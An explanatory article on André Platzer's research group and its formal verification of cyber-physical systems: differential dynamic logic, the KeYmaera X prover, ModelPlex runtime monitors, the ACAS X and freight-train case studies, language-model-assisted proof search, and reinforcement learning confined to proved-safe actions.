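# Formal verification of vehicles, robots and learned controllers by André Platzer's group at Carnegie Mellon and KIT

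## The research group, its logic and its theorem prover

André Platzer is a computer scientist at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany. His research group proves mathematically that the computers controlling trains, aircraft, cars and robots keep those machines out of danger. In such a machine, which engineers call a cyber-physical system, a computer makes decisions at intervals, and the machine moves according to the laws of physics between them. The group uses two tools it developed. Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a formal language for describing these machines, with rules for deducing what they will and will not do. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover, a program that helps people construct proofs in dL and checks every step.

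Most engineers gain confidence in a controller by testing it. Testing finds many mistakes, but Arechiga (2015) pointed out in *Controller Verification and Design with Logical Analysis Support* that design errors can survive even rigorous industrial testing and show up in the finished product. Tests cannot cover every case for a moving machine because position and speed are real numbers. Even one train on a straight track has infinitely many starting situations, and each test run tries only one. A proof can cover them all by using symbols. If v stands for any speed, one argument about v holds for every speed. But the argument is about a model of the train, and somebody still has to check whether the real train behaves like the model.

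### People and places

Platzer received his doctorate from the University of Oldenburg in 2008 and became an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh that October, according to his CV. He founded the Logical Systems Lab there. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, recommended a $200,000 grant for a project called "Faster Verification of AI-based Cyber-physical Systems" (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Andre Platzer*). The group had already put considerable effort into analysing ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The grant was meant to reduce the effort such analysis takes, so that more designers of AI-based machines would do it. It also supported the first public release of the KeYmaera X source code.

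Platzer's CV dates his KIT appointment to July 2022 and his Alexander von Humboldt Professorship for AI, Germany's best-funded research award, to 2023. KIT (2022) had already announced both on 1 June 2022, valuing the award at up to five million euros for the first five years of research in Germany. Sources disagree on whether he kept a title at Carnegie Mellon. His CV ends that professorship in June 2022, but a KIT faculty brochure, *André Platzer // Alexander von Humboldt-Professur für Logik autonomer dynamischer Systeme*, lists him as a professor at both universities, as does *CESAR*, a paper he co-wrote with Kabra, Laurent and colleagues. The most recent evidence, the title page of Qian and Platzer's *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026), lists only KIT.

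The group still has members on both sides of the Atlantic. KIT's *Team* page lists Aditi Kabra of Carnegie Mellon and Stefan Mitsch of DePaul University in Chicago as external researchers. Mitsch is one of the main developers of KeYmaera X. Platzer reports that Kabra has defended her doctoral thesis, which he and Mitsch supervised. Long Qian and Ruben Martins are also at Carnegie Mellon, and Martins wrote a 2025 paper with Kabra, Platzer and others on language models and the formal description of motion. Jonathan Laurent works in Karlsruhe.

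### Hybrid programs and differential dynamic logic

To prove anything about a train, one first has to write the train down. Platzer's notation for this is the hybrid program, which looks like a small programming language except that one of its instructions is a differential equation. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, builds everything from six constructs:

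- `x := e` sets the variable x to the value of e, instantly.
- `?Q` is a test. If the condition Q is true the run goes on, and if not, the run does not count.
- `x' = f(x) & Q` lets x change continuously at the rate f(x), for any length of time, as long as Q stays true.
- `α ∪ β` runs either α or β, and nothing determines which.
- `α; β` runs α and then β.
- `α*` repeats α any number of times, including zero.

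The model leaves choices open deliberately. Nobody knows what the driver in front will do, so the model allows both braking and accelerating, and the proof must cover both. One's own controller can be modelled the same way, by stating which actions are permissible in each situation instead of reproducing the exact software with its comfort settings and engine maps. A proof about that model covers every controller that takes only permissible actions. Such a rule, once proved safe, is called a control envelope.

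Statements about hybrid programs use two brackets. `[α] P` means that P is true after every run of α, and `⟨α⟩ P` means that P is true after at least one run. The square bracket is for safety ("the train never passes the signal"), the angle bracket for getting somewhere ("the train can reach the station"). Most of the group's safety theorems have this shape:

`Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe`

Init is the condition at the start, and the arrow means "implies". Ctrl is the controller, which makes one decision. Plant is the physical part, a differential equation that runs until the next decision. The star repeats the pair for any number of cycles, and Safe is the condition that has to hold at the end of every run. Since the motion may stop at any instant and the loop after any number of cycles, every moment of the journey is the end of some run. Safe therefore has to hold throughout the journey,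 and a train that overruns its signal violates it even if the train then comes back.

### A train that has to stop

Railways give a train permission to travel up to a certain point, the end of its movement authority, by which it must have stopped; Kabra (2023), in *Train Verification and Control Envelope Synthesis*, starts from this setting. Call that point e. The train is at position x with speed v, brakes at a rate B, accelerates at a rate A, and its controller makes a new decision at least every T seconds. In a stripped-down version, with flat track and perfect brakes, the hybrid program is:

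```
Ctrl:   (?(x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e); a := A)  ∪  a := −B
Plant:  t := 0; {x' = v, v' = a, t' = 1 & v ≥ 0 & t ≤ T}
Safe:   x ≤ e
```

The controller may always brake, but it may accelerate only if the test in the first line holds. The test follows from school physics. A train at speed v needs v/B seconds to stop and averages v/2 while braking, so its braking distance is v²/(2B). If it first accelerates for a full cycle, it covers vT + AT²/2 and reaches speed v + AT, so it then needs the braking distance for that higher speed. Both distances together must fit between the train and e. In the plant, the clock t makes the controller decide again after at most T seconds, and the constraint v ≥ 0 prevents the brakes from driving the train backwards.

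If the train is moving at 20 m/s and A, B and T are all 1, braking at once takes 200 m. Accelerating for one second and then braking takes 20.5 m plus 220.5 m, which is 241 m. If 230 m remain, the train can still stop with 30 m to spare, but it must start braking now, because accelerating for one more second before braking would carry it 11 m past the end.

Even this small model shows how tests can miss a bug. Suppose a programmer forgets that the train leaves the cycle at 21 m/s and uses the old speed in the braking term, so that the software accelerates whenever it has at least 220.5 m. Suppose also that once the train brakes, it keeps braking. If it starts 210 m from the end, it stops 10 m short. If it starts at 250 m, it accelerates once, brakes, and stops 9 m short. Both tests pass, but a train that starts at 230 m overruns the end by 11 m.

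The proof rests on a loop invariant: a condition that is true at the start, survives every control cycle, and implies safety. Here it is

`x + v²/(2B) ≤ e`

or in words, the train can still stop in time if it brakes now. Three things need checking. The first is that the condition holds at the start, which is true because Init demands it (along with v ≥ 0 and positive A, B and T). The last is just as quick: v²/(2B) is never negative, so the invariant gives x ≤ e. The real work is in between, in showing that one cycle cannot break the invariant. If the controller brakes, the train uses up track and braking distance at exactly the same rate. If it accelerates for t seconds, the left-hand side grows with t, so it is largest at the full T seconds, and that is the value the controller tested before accelerating.

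This is enough to cover a journey of any length, because if the invariant holds after one cycle, it holds after two, then three, and so on by induction. The argument doesn't depend on a time limit or on particular values of A, B or T. Simulating the next sixty seconds, however carefully, wouldn't show that the invariant holds after that.

In KeYmaera X the middle step becomes a sequence of rule applications that each remove a piece of the program. Platzer (2024) shows this in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems Logic and Its Refinements* with a car that chooses once between two rates of deceleration and must not pass a point m. His starting condition, v² ≤ 2b(m − x), is the train's invariant rearranged. One axiom splits "choose, then drive" into two brackets, another turns the choice into two cases that both need proving, and a third puts the chosen rate into the equations of motion. For the braking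 case, replacing the equations with their solution leaves the claim that −(b/2)t² + vt + x ≤ m for all t ≥ 0. This formula contains only arithmetic over the real numbers, which a computer can decide.

### Facts about motion without solutions

That last replacement works for a car on a straight road but for few other systems. Most differential equations have no closed-form solution, and those that do can lead to arithmetic that no algorithm can decide. dL avoids this problem with differential invariants, which are conditions that can be proved from the direction in which quantities are changing. In the simplest case, a quantity that starts at zero and has a rate of change of zero stays at zero. For the braking train, the rate of change of x + v²/(2B) is x' + v·v'/B. Substituting x' = v and v' = −B gives v − v = 0, so the quantity is constant and the train's margin does not change. With 230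 m left at 20 m/s the margin is 30 m, and a second later, with 210.5 m left at 19 m/s, it is still 30 m. The proof does not require working out where the train is at any given time. For an inequality, it is enough that the quantity does not change in the direction that would violate it. When one invariant is not enough, the prover can first establish an auxiliary fact and then use it as a limit on the motion (a differential cut), or add an invented variable with its own equation to make the proof work (a differential ghost). KIT's brochure traces this approach back to Henri Poincaré, who in 1881 wanted to understand differential equations without studying their solutions, which are usually harder to study.

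### Why anyone should believe KeYmaera X

A machine-checked proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it, so KeYmaera X keeps its proof-checking core very small. KIT's *KeYmaera X Theorem Prover for Hybrid Systems* puts the core at about 2,000 lines of code. Everything else, including the automated search for proofs and invariants, has to pass its steps through that core, so a bug in the search code can waste time but cannot get a false theorem accepted.

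The core can be this small because it uses uniform substitution, which Platzer (2016) worked out for dL in *A Complete Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic*. Provers usually contain rule templates, each with its own conditions on when it applies, and mistakes are easy to make in those conditions. KeYmaera X stores its axioms as a finite list of plain formulas and fills in their placeholders with one general operation, so the conditions only have to be implemented once. Bohrer, Rahli and colleagues (2017), in *Formally verified differential dynamic logic*, give an example of what can go wrong. One axiom states that a property holds after setting x to some value exactly when the value itself has the property. Carelessly filling it in with the value 1 and the property "x = 1" gives the result that "after setting x to 1, x equals 1" holds exactly when x equals 1 already.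 The first part is always true, but the second is false whenever x starts with a different value, so the core has to refuse that substitution.

Bohrer and colleagues then used two independent proof assistants, Isabelle and Coq, to formalise the proof that dL's rules never derive a falsehood, so that a mistake would have to get past both. This work exposed a subtle bug in how KeYmaera X renamed variables, which could have let it accept a wrong proof. The developers fixed the bug. At NASA's Langley Research Center, Slagel, Moscato and colleagues have formalised dL in another proof assistant, PVS.

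Despite its small core, KeYmaera X also relies on large outside programs, calling Mathematica or Z3 for the arithmetic left over at the end of a proof. It can check some of their answers independently, but in practice only for problems of medium difficulty, according to Platzer's overview. Errors are a real concern because, according to KIT's brochure, the group's work on verified procedures for real arithmetic turned up hundreds of contradictions in unverified tools.

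In 2026, Qian and Platzer used a newer proof assistant, Lean, to check the output of reachability tools. These tools compute a tube around all the paths a system can take from a given set of starting points over a fixed time. They are fast, but they work numerically, and rounding errors make them hard to trust. Qian and Platzer wrote a checker, built on a formalisation of dL in Lean, that takes a tool's tube and verifies the reasoning behind it. Of 17 results on standard benchmark problems, the checker accepted all eight from a tool called Ariadne and rejected all nine from two others, Flow\* and JuliaReach. A rejected result may still be correct, since rejection means only that the tool's justification fails, but Qian and Platzer used the failures to produce tubes that were wrong.

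KeYmaera X was slow in the same experiment. On one chemical-reaction benchmark, it took 459 seconds for the first 10 of 10,001 steps, while the Lean checker did all 10,001 in 103 seconds. On most other problems, KeYmaera X could not finish a single step in reasonable time. It has no fast arithmetic for concrete numbers. The Lean checker is fast because it runs as compiled code, so trusting it also means trusting Lean's compiler.

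### What the completeness theorems promise

So dL does not prove false statements, as far as anyone can tell. Platzer also has a series of theorems about whether it can prove all true ones, but they are easy to read too much into.

The oldest result, from 2008, is a relative one. dL could derive every true statement about hybrid programs if an oracle supplied every true fact about differential equations alone. In 2012 Platzer showed that facts about purely step-by-step programs would also suffice. It follows that a suitable loop invariant always exists and that dL can express it. However, no such oracle exists, and safety of hybrid systems is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can settle every case.

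Platzer and Yong Kiam Tan proved a stronger theorem about differential invariants. For polynomial equations and conditions in ordinary real arithmetic, dL can prove every true invariant and disprove every false one. *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (2026) notes that these proofs can be found effectively. A person or a search program still has to propose the invariant.

In 2025, Platzer and Qian added a third kind of result, for questions about a limited period of time. It applies when the starting values and the time span are compact (closed and bounded, such as "between 19 and 21 m/s, for the next minute") and the property is open, meaning roughly that a small enough disturbance cannot make it false. "The train stays strictly short of e" is open, but "the train gets no further than e" is not, because even a tiny disturbance could push a train standing exactly at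 e past it. dL can prove every true property of this kind. The abstract in *Publications by André Platzer (with abstracts)* describes a computable procedure that turns error bounds for numerical solutions into symbolic proofs. The Lean checker grew from similar ideas. Proving a property for the train's whole working life, which has no fixed end, still requires the loop invariant.

None of this makes verification fully automatic in practice, because a computable problem can still take longer to solve than anyone will wait. The time needed to decide real arithmetic grows doubly exponentially with the number of alternations between "for all" and "there exists" in the formula. Platzer says that scaling limits do stop some proofs, and that the remedy is a person who understands the design and can supply what the prover failed to find.

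### ModelPlex: from the model to the train

Everything so far is about a model, and a proof about a model doesn't by itself make a real vehicle safer. Platzer's example is that saving a verified model of a bouncing ball under the name of a car makes no car on the road safer. There is also a gap between the proof and the software. Kabra (2024) notes in *Verified Control Envelope Synthesis for Hybrid Systems* that most industrial controllers are too complicated to verify. The program that drives the train will therefore usually not be the one in the proof.

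Mitsch and Platzer developed ModelPlex, which closes both gaps with checks that run while the machine operates. KeYmaera X derives the checks from the verified model, along with a proof that they are correct. If the checks pass, the safety theorem applies to the current run.

A controller monitor checks each decision before it takes effect. In the train example, it accepts a requested acceleration of −B, or of A if x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e. The check does not depend on how the software chose the acceleration, so the software can be a thousand pages of legacy code or a neural network. At 20 m/s with 230 m to go, the monitor rejects a request to accelerate, because accelerating and then stopping would take 241 m, and it brakes instead. The monitor can also be stricter than safety requires. Coasting for a second and then stopping would take only 220 m, but the monitor rejects coasting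 too, because the model includes only full acceleration and full braking. Permitting more actions would require a broader model and a new proof.

Such a formula is written for infinitely precise numbers, which no processor has, so running it on real hardware takes some care. A follow-up system, VeriPhy, translates the monitors into machine code, with a proof for each stage of the translation.

The model monitor checks whether the plant model could have produced the change between successive measurements. After t seconds at acceleration a, with t no more than T, the train should have speed v + at and should have moved vt + at²/2. (Any real sensor would violate these exact equations, but Mitsch and Platzer have extended ModelPlex to allow for measurement uncertainty.) So a train that brakes for one second from 20 m/s should be doing 19 m/s, 19.5 m further on. If the rails are wet and the brakes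 deliver only half of what the model assumes, the train is doing 19.5 m/s after 19.75 m, and the monitor raises the alarm within one cycle. That alarm may come too late to prevent an overrun. At half the braking rate, the train needed 400 m to stop from 20 m/s and had only 230 m, and the fallback in the proof is to apply the same weakened brakes.

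## Proofs for aircraft, trains and ground robots

For the small train, the same people could write the controller and the proof. Most machines worth verifying already have a controller, usually one that wasn't designed with proofs in mind. One example is ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance system then mandatory on large passenger aircraft. Both systems monitor the surrounding traffic and tell the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close.

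### How ACAS X picks an advisory

ACAS X looks up its advice in a table. Its designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action has estimated probabilities of leading to different next situations. They gave a near mid-air collision a large negative score and each advisory a small one, because needless alarms distract pilots. A computer then calculated the expected total score of every action in every situation on a grid and stored the results. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the nearest grid points and picks the action with the best score, after corrections for factors such as closeness to the ground. It has 16 advisories, ranging from "do not climb faster than 2,000 feet per minute" to "climb at 2,500 or more", plus "clear of conflict", which requires no action from the pilot.

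A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. These distances define a zone, shaped like a hockey puck, around one's own aircraft (the ownship) that the other aircraft (the intruder) must not enter.

ACAS X can't prevent every collision, so nobody can prove that it does. If two aircraft fly head-on at the same height and are already too close, no advisory helps. Running the whole table through a theorem prover isn't feasible either, because interpolation creates at least half a trillion cases. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) first worked out when each advisory is safe, without looking at the table, and proved those conditions correct. They then checked whether the table's advisories met them.

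### A safe region for each advisory

For the advisory "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", the model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at g/4 or more until the aircraft reaches that rate, and then maintains at least that rate. The slowest compliant climb accelerates at exactly g/4 and then holds exactly 1,500 feet per minute. Every other compliant response keeps the aircraft at or above this path, so an intruder is safe under every compliant response if it stays below the puck all along this path or clear of it to the side.

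Let r be the horizontal distance, c the closing speed, h the intruder's height above the ownship, v the ownship's climb rate relative to the intruder, w the target rate and a the minimum acceleration. For a climb advisory whose target the pilot has yet to reach, the safe region is:

```
n(t) = vt + at²/2             until the target rate is reached
n(t) = wt − (w − v)²/(2a)     afterwards
Safe:  for every t ≥ 0,  |r − ct| > 500  or  h < n(t) − 100
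```

Suppose both aircraft fly level at the same height and the gap between them shrinks by 800 feet per second. On the lazy path, the ownship needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, and in that time the gap shrinks by about 4,440 feet. The advisory is therefore safe only if the intruder is more than about 4,940 feet away. If the pilot takes five seconds to react and flies level during that time, the required distance grows by another 4,000 feet. The proof has to cover a worse case, because the full model lets the pilot accelerate at up to g/3 in the wrong direction during the delay.

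In each round of the hybrid program's loop, ACAS X either keeps its advisory or issues a new one whose safe region contains the intruder, the pilot chooses any acceleration that complies with the advisory, and both aircraft move. The theorem rules out a near mid-air collision after any number of rounds, assuming that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, the ownship doesn't turn, and ACAS X knows all positions and speeds exactly.

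The condition "for every t" is convenient in a proof but impractical for checking billions of table entries. An algorithm could in theory remove it, but would take too long, so Jeannin and colleagues described the region's boundary by hand as a chain of parabolas and straight lines. They proved that this description is equivalent to the original. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the two descriptions to show how a safety proof for one can carry over to the other with little extra work.

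### What the comparison found

In a small first comparison, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues checked the July 2014 version of the table in 4,461,600 head-on situations. The table's advice failed the safety condition in 44,306 of them. In 11,524 of those, the intruder was too close for any advisory to help. In the remaining 32,782, a different advisory would have been provably safe.

For the next version they checked all 648,591,384,375 grid points. With a pilot who reacts after three seconds, 15.2 billion points (2.3%) were counterexamples, where the table's advice failed the condition but some other advisory passed. The other 97.7% includes points where no advisory passes. In the journal version, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) ran this check only on the roughly 196 billion points where no earlier advisory was in force. They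 again found about 15 billion counterexamples, which is closer to 8% of this smaller set.

Some of these were real faults. In one, the ownship climbs at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 4,000 feet away, 1,200 feet higher and descending just as fast. Without an advisory, the ownship would be above the intruder well before they met, and they would pass about 1,000 feet apart. The table's advisory is "do not climb", so the pilot levels off, and some 20 seconds later the intruder passes 67 feet away. The main cause was a poor estimate of horizontal timing in the table, which the developers began improving. The ACAS X team had independently found a very similar case by simulation.

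Most counterexamples are much less alarming. ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later if necessary, while the first safe regions assume that the pilot follows the same advisory forever. When the researchers ran counterexamples through the full system, later advisories resolved many of them, but not all. The journal version therefore proves a more forgiving condition, under which an advisory is acceptable if a later one can still make the encounter safe. This reduces the number of counterexamples to between 32 and 899 million, depending on how quickly the pilot reacts and how hard the aircraft may accelerate.

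The remaining cases are more worrying because a later correction may come too late. In one example, both aircraft are descending, 1,500 feet apart, with the intruder 300 feet higher and descending faster. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. The ownship is already descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and the strongest advisory available is to descend at 2,500 feet per minute, so it cannot get out from under the intruder by descending, though a climb would have worked.

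The comparison would not have verified ACAS X even if it had found no problems. Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test of the table, not a verification, because it covers only the grid points. Between those points, interpolation can pick an advisory that is best at none of the surrounding points. The comparison also leaves out the corrections made in flight. Conversely, the safe regions are conservative, so failing the condition doesn't prove that a collision is possible.

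The FAA paid for this work, and Jeannin and colleagues report that the counterexamples had already led to design improvements by 2015. The team was also discussing with the developers how to build the safe regions into ACAS X, for instance by running a ModelPlex-style check on each final advisory and replacing any that failed. Neither the 2015 paper nor the journal version reports that the FAA built them in.

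### When the other pilot manoeuvres too

The weakest assumption here is that the intruder keeps flying straight. A real pilot who sees another aircraft coming will probably react, and may react wrongly. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) dropped this assumption in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* by modeling the encounter as a game.

They used differential game logic (dGL), which extends dL to two players. A safety proof in dL has to cover every choice in the program, whoever makes it, whereas dGL assigns each choice to one of the players. A dGL formula can express that a player has a winning strategy, which is a way to reach the goal whatever the opponent does. Here the ownship's pilot wins if no near mid-air collision ever happens. A strategy that wins against a hostile intruder also works if the intruder is merely confused.

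The ownship's pilot chooses her own acceleration. The opponent chooses the intruder's acceleration and may change it any number of times before she can respond, because ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and speed but not its acceleration. The opponent also picks the advisory from those that pass the safety test, because the theorem should hold for all of them. If the pilot's side picked, the theorem would show only that at least one of them works.

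The ownship's winning strategy is to add the intruder's maximum vertical acceleration to its own minimum. For example, if both are g/4, the ownship accelerates at g/2. Its acceleration relative to the intruder is then at least g/4 whatever the intruder does, as it would be against an intruder that never reacted, so the old safe region still applies. This only works if the ownship can accelerate that hard, so the theorem doesn't cover an intruder that is more agile than the ownship.

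Cleaveland and colleagues verified seven models of this kind. In the most demanding one, the intruder can change its vertical speed and ACAS X can correct its advice later. The intruder can manoeuvre horizontally only in a simpler model, where each advisory must be safe forever. The new theorems are weaker than the earlier proof in one respect, because they show only that a good enough response exists, whereas the earlier proof covered every pilot who complies with the advisory. They don't guarantee safety for a pilot who complies at the usual g/4 while an intruder is climbing into her path.

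### Freight trains that brake slowly

The small train had perfect brakes and flat track, which gave it a stopping distance of v²/(2B). Freight trains are less obliging. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety in the United States, has a standard model of how they move. In 2022, Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model*, gave the first safety proof for it with all its relevant forces:

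```
mass × acceleration = engine − brakes − slope − curve − resistance
brakes     = min(F₀ + f·t, Fmax)
resistance = c₁·weight + c₂·axles + c₃·weight·v + c₄·v²
```

The brake line is there because air brakes take time to build up force. Pressure has to travel along the pipes of the whole train, so the force starts at F₀ and increases at the rate f until it reaches its maximum. Suppose the small train, at 20 m/s, needs ten seconds to reach its full braking of 1 m/s². It then stops in about 296 m instead of 200 m, or roughly 330 m on a 1% downhill slope. A controller that used the simple formula would brake about 130 m too late on that slope, even with a correct proof, because the proof would assume flat track and instant brakes.

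The forces on a train change as it slows down, because slope depends on its position and resistance on its speed. The exact stopping distance comes from solving the equations of motion, but even without the air brakes, the solution contains trigonometric functions, and no algorithm can decide arithmetic with those in general. Kabra and colleagues therefore gave the controller a polynomial formula and proved that the formula never underestimates the true distance. An overestimate is safe but makes the train stop short, which wastes track, so they began with a crude estimate and refined it to account for slope and curves, then the air brakes, then resistance.

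The train proof has to hold for any railway line, so it treats slope and curvature as unknown functions of position with known limits. Uniform substitution can then insert the Federal Railroad Administration's formulas, or the figures for a particular train, and the safety result still holds.

Kabra's plain-language account, *Designing a Verified Train Protection System* (2023), compares the verified controller with a braking algorithm developed for the FRA. In the best simulated cases, the verified controller stopped the train only a quarter as far short of its target as that algorithm did, and it did not overrun in any scenario tested. The proof therefore allowed less cautious braking, which railways would pay for.

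The FRA funded the research, but there is no sign that a railway uses it. Kabra describes the system as a proof of concept and mentions gaps between the research and what industry would find useful. The same work appears in a patent document, *Systems and Methods for Verifying Train Controllers*, which shows that somebody saw commercial value in it, but not that anyone has used it.

### What "safe" means for a robot among people

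Platzer lists obstacle avoidance by ground robots as a use of KeYmaera X, alongside ACAS X and the FRA model. A robot's safety condition is not as easy to state as a train's, because a person can walk into a robot that is standing still, and no controller can prevent that. The condition therefore has to specify which collisions the controller should prevent.

If nothing else moves, the argument used for the train is enough to prove that the robot will never hit anything. Roboticists call this static safety. The proof uses the robot's braking power and reaction time.

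Among moving obstacles, the usual promise is passive safety: if a collision happens, the robot is at rest. For this the robot has to know how fast the obstacles can move. With speed v, braking rate b and a top obstacle speed of V, it must start braking while the distance is still greater than

`v²/(2b) + V·v/b`

plus an allowance for its control cycle. The second term is the ground that the obstacle can cover while the robot brakes. A robot at 2 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s² stops in 2 m, but it takes two seconds, and someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers 3 m in that time. It needs 5 m. If the person is in fact running at 4 m/s, the assumption is false, and they meet while the robot is still doing about 1 m/s.

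A passively safe robot can still stop right in front of somebody. Passive friendly safety also requires it to leave the other party enough room to stop, which means making assumptions about how quickly the other party reacts and how hard it can brake. A walker who needs a second to react and then slows down at 1.5 m/s² covers another 2.25 m, so the robot has to begin braking at 7.25 m. If the robot can only see ahead, the guarantee has to exclude people who come from behind, and the robot must be able to stop within the space it can see.

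### Proofs without the expert

These proofs are slow to write and require rare skills. The proof script for one of the aircraft games has 3,402 steps, and Cleaveland and colleagues had to simplify much of the arithmetic by hand before the computer could finish it. Few new designs will be verified if each one takes a specialist weeks.

CESAR, by Kabra and colleagues, is a program that constructs the control envelope. It starts from a sketch that lists the possible actions, the equations of motion and the safety condition. It fills in the invariant and, for each action, a test for when the controller may take it. An allowed action must always lead back to a state where the invariant holds. A controller that never moves the vehicle would often meet this requirement, so CESAR searches for the most permissive solution it can find. It begins with the states from which repeating a single action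 forever is safe. For the small train, that action is braking, and the states are those where x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, which is the invariant from the hand-made proof. The test for acceleration is then whether one cycle of it ends in such a state.

The automatic tools still could not solve harder problems. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) tried a language model on five of them: a predator and prey population, a train with air brakes, a chemical reaction, the coolant system of a nuclear plant and an electronic oscillator. The language model first describes the problem in words, then writes a proof script, which KeYmaera X runs. If the script fails, the language model summarises what went wrong and what to try next, then writes another.

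| Method | Proofs found |
|---|---|
| KeYmaera X's own automation | 0 of 5 |
| Language model given all its past attempts | 2 of 5 |
| Language model that summarises its failures | 5 of 5 |

In the population problem, a forest department must keep two species, such as foxes and rabbits, above minimum numbers forever. It can add animals, but only at unpredictable intervals. The equations have a balance point at which neither population changes. If both populations start at or below that point, the department can top them up to it, and they will stay there however long the next interval lasts. The language model found this strategy and wrote a 49-line script for it, including a workaround for a KeYmaera X bug that blocked a legitimate step.

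The researchers report anecdotally that the coolant proof had taken a human expert three days. The language model's first batch of runs on it took 47 minutes and cost about seven dollars. The researchers allowed up to eight runs and 24 dollars per problem. Five problems are a small sample, and the researchers chose them. But they used GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, so the five-out-of-five result more likely understates than overstates what the method can do.

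Constructing control envelopes went slightly less well. With four runs and ten dollars per problem, Kabra and colleagues solved four of the five problems, while the only earlier tool general enough to attempt them solved none. The unsolved problem was apparently the coolant system, which used up its whole budget.

A language model can suggest proof scripts without making a safety proof less trustworthy, because KeYmaera X's small core checks its suggestions, as it does for any other proof search, and rejects bad ones. For envelopes, Z3 or KeYmaera X checks each guess. Even if the model is wrong nine times out of ten, a script that passes is as trustworthy as one written by Platzer, though a model that fails so often costs more money to use.

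However, the checker doesn't test whether the theorem is the right one. It would accept a proof about a freight train with instant brakes or an intruder that never turns. In one variant of the envelope experiment, which skipped the initial planning, the language model produced an envelope that passed every check but followed a different strategy from the one the user requested.

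## Reinforcement learning inside proved limits

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error, so nobody has to design one. A program called the learner tries actions and after each one receives a reward, a number that is high when things go well. Over thousands of attempts, it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, to collect as much reward as possible. For a train, the reward might be higher when it arrives early and uses little energy.

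A reinforcement learner finds out that an action is bad by taking it. A train may overrun its stopping point many times before it learns to brake early enough, and it may never learn if the reward doesn't penalise overruns enough. A proof can rule out bad actions without trying them, but only where its model is accurate. It also doesn't help the train drive well, since a train that brakes forever satisfies the safety theorem. Platzer's group combines the two by letting the learner choose only among actions the proof allows and using the reward to teach it which of those to prefer.

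### Justified speculative control

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, called their version of this idea justified speculative control. Before any training starts, someone proves a control envelope safe in KeYmaera X, and ModelPlex derives a controller monitor and a model monitor from it. Each control cycle then goes as follows:

1. The model monitor compares the machine's latest movement with the plant model.
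2. If they agree, the controller monitor removes every action outside the control envelope, and the learner picks one of the rest.
3. If they disagree, the learner may pick any action at all.
4. The machine moves, and the learner updates its policy.

For the small train at 20 m/s with 230 m left, the second step leaves braking as the only allowed action. With 300 m left, accelerating is also allowed, and the learner can find out which action brings more reward.

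The third step looks reckless because, on wet rails, it would let the learner accelerate just when the train most needs to brake. The argument for it is that the envelope was proved safe only relative to the model, so once the model is wrong, there is no proof that staying inside the envelope helps. Fulton and Platzer also tried a variant that, while the model does not fit, rewards the learner for getting back to situations that the model describes. Neither version has a safety guarantee during that time.

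The safety theorem starts from a proof of `Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe`. If training begins in a state that satisfies Init and the model is accurate, then every state the learner reaches is safe, including during training. Accurate here means that Plant could have produced whatever the machine does after an allowed action. The theorem holds because each step of training is one run of Ctrl followed by Plant, so the whole session is one of the runs the proof already covers. It also requires that the learner observe the machine's state exactly and that the envelope always leave it at least one action.

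An accurate model in this sense has to include everything that can happen, however rarely. Fulton and Platzer argue in *Safe AI for CPS* that a designer can't leave out a disturbance just because its probability is only 5%, since it may well occur on a long enough drive.

### The cruise-control experiment

Fulton and Platzer tried the method on a simulated adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a suitable distance behind another. The learner could accelerate, brake or hold its speed relative to the lead car. It used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how much future reward each action promises in each state. They trained one learner with the monitors and one without, then ran both policies from 12,848 starting states, leaving out those from which even full braking would have ended in a crash. After 100,000 training steps, the results were:

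| Learner | Crashed | Lost the lead car | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |

The learner with monitors never entered an unsafe state during training either, as the theorem predicts. The table is much weaker evidence of good driving. The unrestricted learner crashed from 82% of the starting states, almost as many as after 1,000 steps, so it had learned almost nothing and was easy to beat. The learner with monitors fell too far behind the lead car from 96% of them. The paper's text describes it as falling behind less often than the unrestricted learner, but the paper's figures show the reverse. The safety condition only requires the car to avoid collisions, so a car that keeps dropping back satisfies it.

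In a second experiment, Fulton and Platzer made the simulator deviate from the model. With a probability of 5%, it moved the cars two units closer together than the model allowed. The policies trained with monitors now crashed from three to seven starting states, depending on the length of training, while those trained without monitors crashed from more than 10,500. Rewarding the learner for returning to modelled situations made little difference. When the disturbance had a probability of 50%, this reward reduced the crashes from 41 to 34, which could be chance.

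### Several candidate models

With only one model, the guarantee ends when the system first behaves differently from the model. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) instead starts with several candidate models, each with its own proof and monitors. The learner may take an action only if the controller monitors of all remaining candidates accept it. After each step, the algorithm discards the candidates that are inconsistent with the observed behavior. If one candidate is accurate, it is never discarded, so its safety theorem covers the whole run even though nobody knows which candidate it is.

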